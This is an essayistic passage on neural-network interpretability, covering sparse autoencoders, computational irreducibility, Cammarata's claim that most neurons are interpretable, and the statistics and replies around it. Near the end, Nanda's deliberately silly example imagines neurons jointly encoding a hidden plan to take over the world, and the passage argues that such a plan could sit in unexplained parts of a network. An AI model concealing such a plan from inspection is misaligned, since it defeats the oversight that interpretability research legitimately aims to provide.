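By 2025 the main tool of mechanistic interpretability was the sparse autoencoder. Researchers had turned to it because single neurons seemed to make no sense. They were often polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat" while 1 and 3 mean "chair", so neuron 1 has no meaning by itself. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the concepts from these combinations.

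In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported a practical test of how well probes detect harmful requests, including ones worded in ways the probes had not seen in training. Ordinary probes detected them almost perfectly. Probes that used only a few components from a sparse autoencoder did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

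A sparse autoencoder should have had an advantage here if it had found the concepts the model used, because a detector based on the concept of harm ought to work for any wording. But the test covered only one kind of task, and the ordinary probes that did better also read the model's internals. A tool that detects harm less well might still be better for discovering things nobody has thought to look for. A probe can't do that because someone has to choose what to train it on.

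Another problem is that sparse autoencoders can find components that look meaningful in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some components in trained models clearly come from learning, but the usual overall scores often don't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

### Computational irreducibility

Ball relied on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility to argue that networks may never have a full explanation. Wolfram's favourite example is a row of black and white cells from which a simple rule produces the next row. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell is black in the next row when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell is black in the next row only when it and its right neighbour are both white.

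When the first row has one black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white in successive rows, and then continues without any obvious pattern. The standard way to find its colour in the millionth row is to work out the rows before it. Wolfram suspects there is no real shortcut, but he hadn't proved this even for his favourite example in 2019, when he was offering a prize to anyone who could settle it.

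In 2024 he argued that trained networks are full of this sort of computation. He compared training to building a wall from irregular stones. The builder finds stones that happen to fit, and the wall stands, but nobody can give a simple reason for the shape of each stone.

This may be a good description of some networks, but irreducibility mainly makes it hard to predict a long process without running it. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, and anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run it. The idea applies better to an agent that works for days, since each action affects the next. The modular addition network also shows that training can produce something with a short explanation, even if nobody designed it that way. Wolfram himself thinks irreducible systems contain pockets where shortcuts exist. So the argument gives a reason to doubt that people will ever explain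 everything about a network, but it doesn't let us predict how much they will explain.

### Mechanisms in living things

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook are more hopeful about complex systems. In a 2024 paper, they complain that most research on explainable AI divides the problem into small pieces. One tool explains a single output to a customer and another helps an engineer find a bug, but nobody learns how the whole system works. They think safety requires this broader understanding, and that AI researchers should look for it as life scientists do, by combining several strategies so that each discovery guides the next.

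Biology has many encouraging examples. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used experiments on a very large nerve fibre from a squid to explain how a nerve cell sends a signal. Sodium flows into the cell, which raises its voltage, and then potassium flows out, which lowers it again. They could predict the shape and speed of the signal from a few equations without following individual atoms.

This is a good answer to the claim that complex systems don't have mechanisms that people can find. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that biologists don't start from subatomic particles, but they do study cells and molecules, and a network's neurons may be more like cells than particles. However, Hodgkin and Huxley explained the squid's nerve impulses, not how it decides where to swim. Biologists have also had a very long time to find mechanisms, and their knowledge can still be too partial to prevent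 harm. Immunologists knew how the drug TGN1412 attached to T cells, but the six volunteers who were given it still had a cytokine storm.

### The cat and car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade the field that neurons were hopelessly tangled, announced that he had been wrong. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons do have an understandable job, and that researchers can therefore study networks directly instead of using sparse autoencoders to untangle them first. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

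Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. The neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote used it to show that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. When he looked at the pictures again, he thought they shared a V shape. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes reduce its activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train as further examples. It also reports that Cammarata revised his essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

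Researchers had considered this kind of explanation before. *what are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that a neuron that responds to cats and cars really detects sleekness. If so, pictures made to excite the neuron as much as possible should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. The post says that experiments on neurons like this one had produced only cats and cars. Either those experiments missed something, or nobody had looked for the right shape in the results.

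A clever person can find something in common between almost any five objects, so a good explanation of what a neuron responds to also has to predict what it will respond to next. Ball's commentary in Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that all of these come from Italy. Ball means this to show that a neuron can make sense in a way people don't expect, but the Italian explanation would still need to be tested on new examples.

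Cammarata has evidence beyond this one neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 made sense. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He thinks the original neurons were hard to interpret because the old design learned poorly, not because of superposition.

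He attributes most of the remaining confusion to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another example from the essay, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some coded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

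### How many neurons make sense

The change in the numbers looks enormous:

| Model | Year | Share of neurons | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% | Interpretable, by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of a sample of 500 | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% | One main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately |

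The 70% figure comes from Hindustan Times. With a random sample of 500, the sampling error would be only about four percentage points either way. The figure depends much more on what counts as one meaning. In 2023 a GPT-4 program wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model and scored how well they predicted the neurons' activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about a third of 1%, scored at least 0.8, and that the method worked worse on larger models. In 2026 Cammarata had much better AI tools and asked an easier question, and as thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

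For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that another 7% of cases have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood, but he says the figures depend on how strictly people define "one thing" and whether they include weak activity. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. He calls all these audits preliminary. He hopes that reading neurons might be most of what people need, but he calls this highly speculative.

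In November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). It tested whether written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could predict what those neurons do. This is the right kind of test, because a description that only names a plausible theme is less likely to pass it. Given a neuron's description, another AI model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random passages with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

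Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at a time, an investigator has fewer to examine. But this model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons and ignores the others, and they measured only the groups that received the token.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous and unreviewed post, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. For each one, it asked how many neurons had to stay on to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token. Nobody could read 286,000 neurons to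 find out why a model chose one word, though software might. The study doesn't test whether those neurons have clear meanings, which is Cammarata's main claim.

Other researchers have found some support for studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's steps takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder components. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. For example, one neuron helps the model produce "John" in two very different contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

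There is also contrary evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly connected with a concept were consistently polysemantic, though different concepts tended to produce different levels of activity. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that the odd combinations were similar across models, and so not random, but that people can't fully make sense of them. This fits Cammarata's view that the groupings have reasons, but gives less support to his view that we can usually identify those reasons.

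### Nanda's objection

Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

He also worries that people could understand a lot about what neurons do and still miss something important. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might be harmless by itself but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Checking for such combinations would be hard, because GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons.

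Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron that people understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. That may well help explain ordinary behaviour. It helps less with guaranteeing that nothing is hidden, because even a small unexplained part of a network might be enough for a dangerous plan.

Declaring a network safe requires knowing much more about it than finding a problem does. Caruana could reject the pneumonia network after reading one bad rule, without knowing what else it had learned. But even if Cammarata is right about 90% of neurons, the dangerous part of a network could be in the other 10% or in how the neurons work together.
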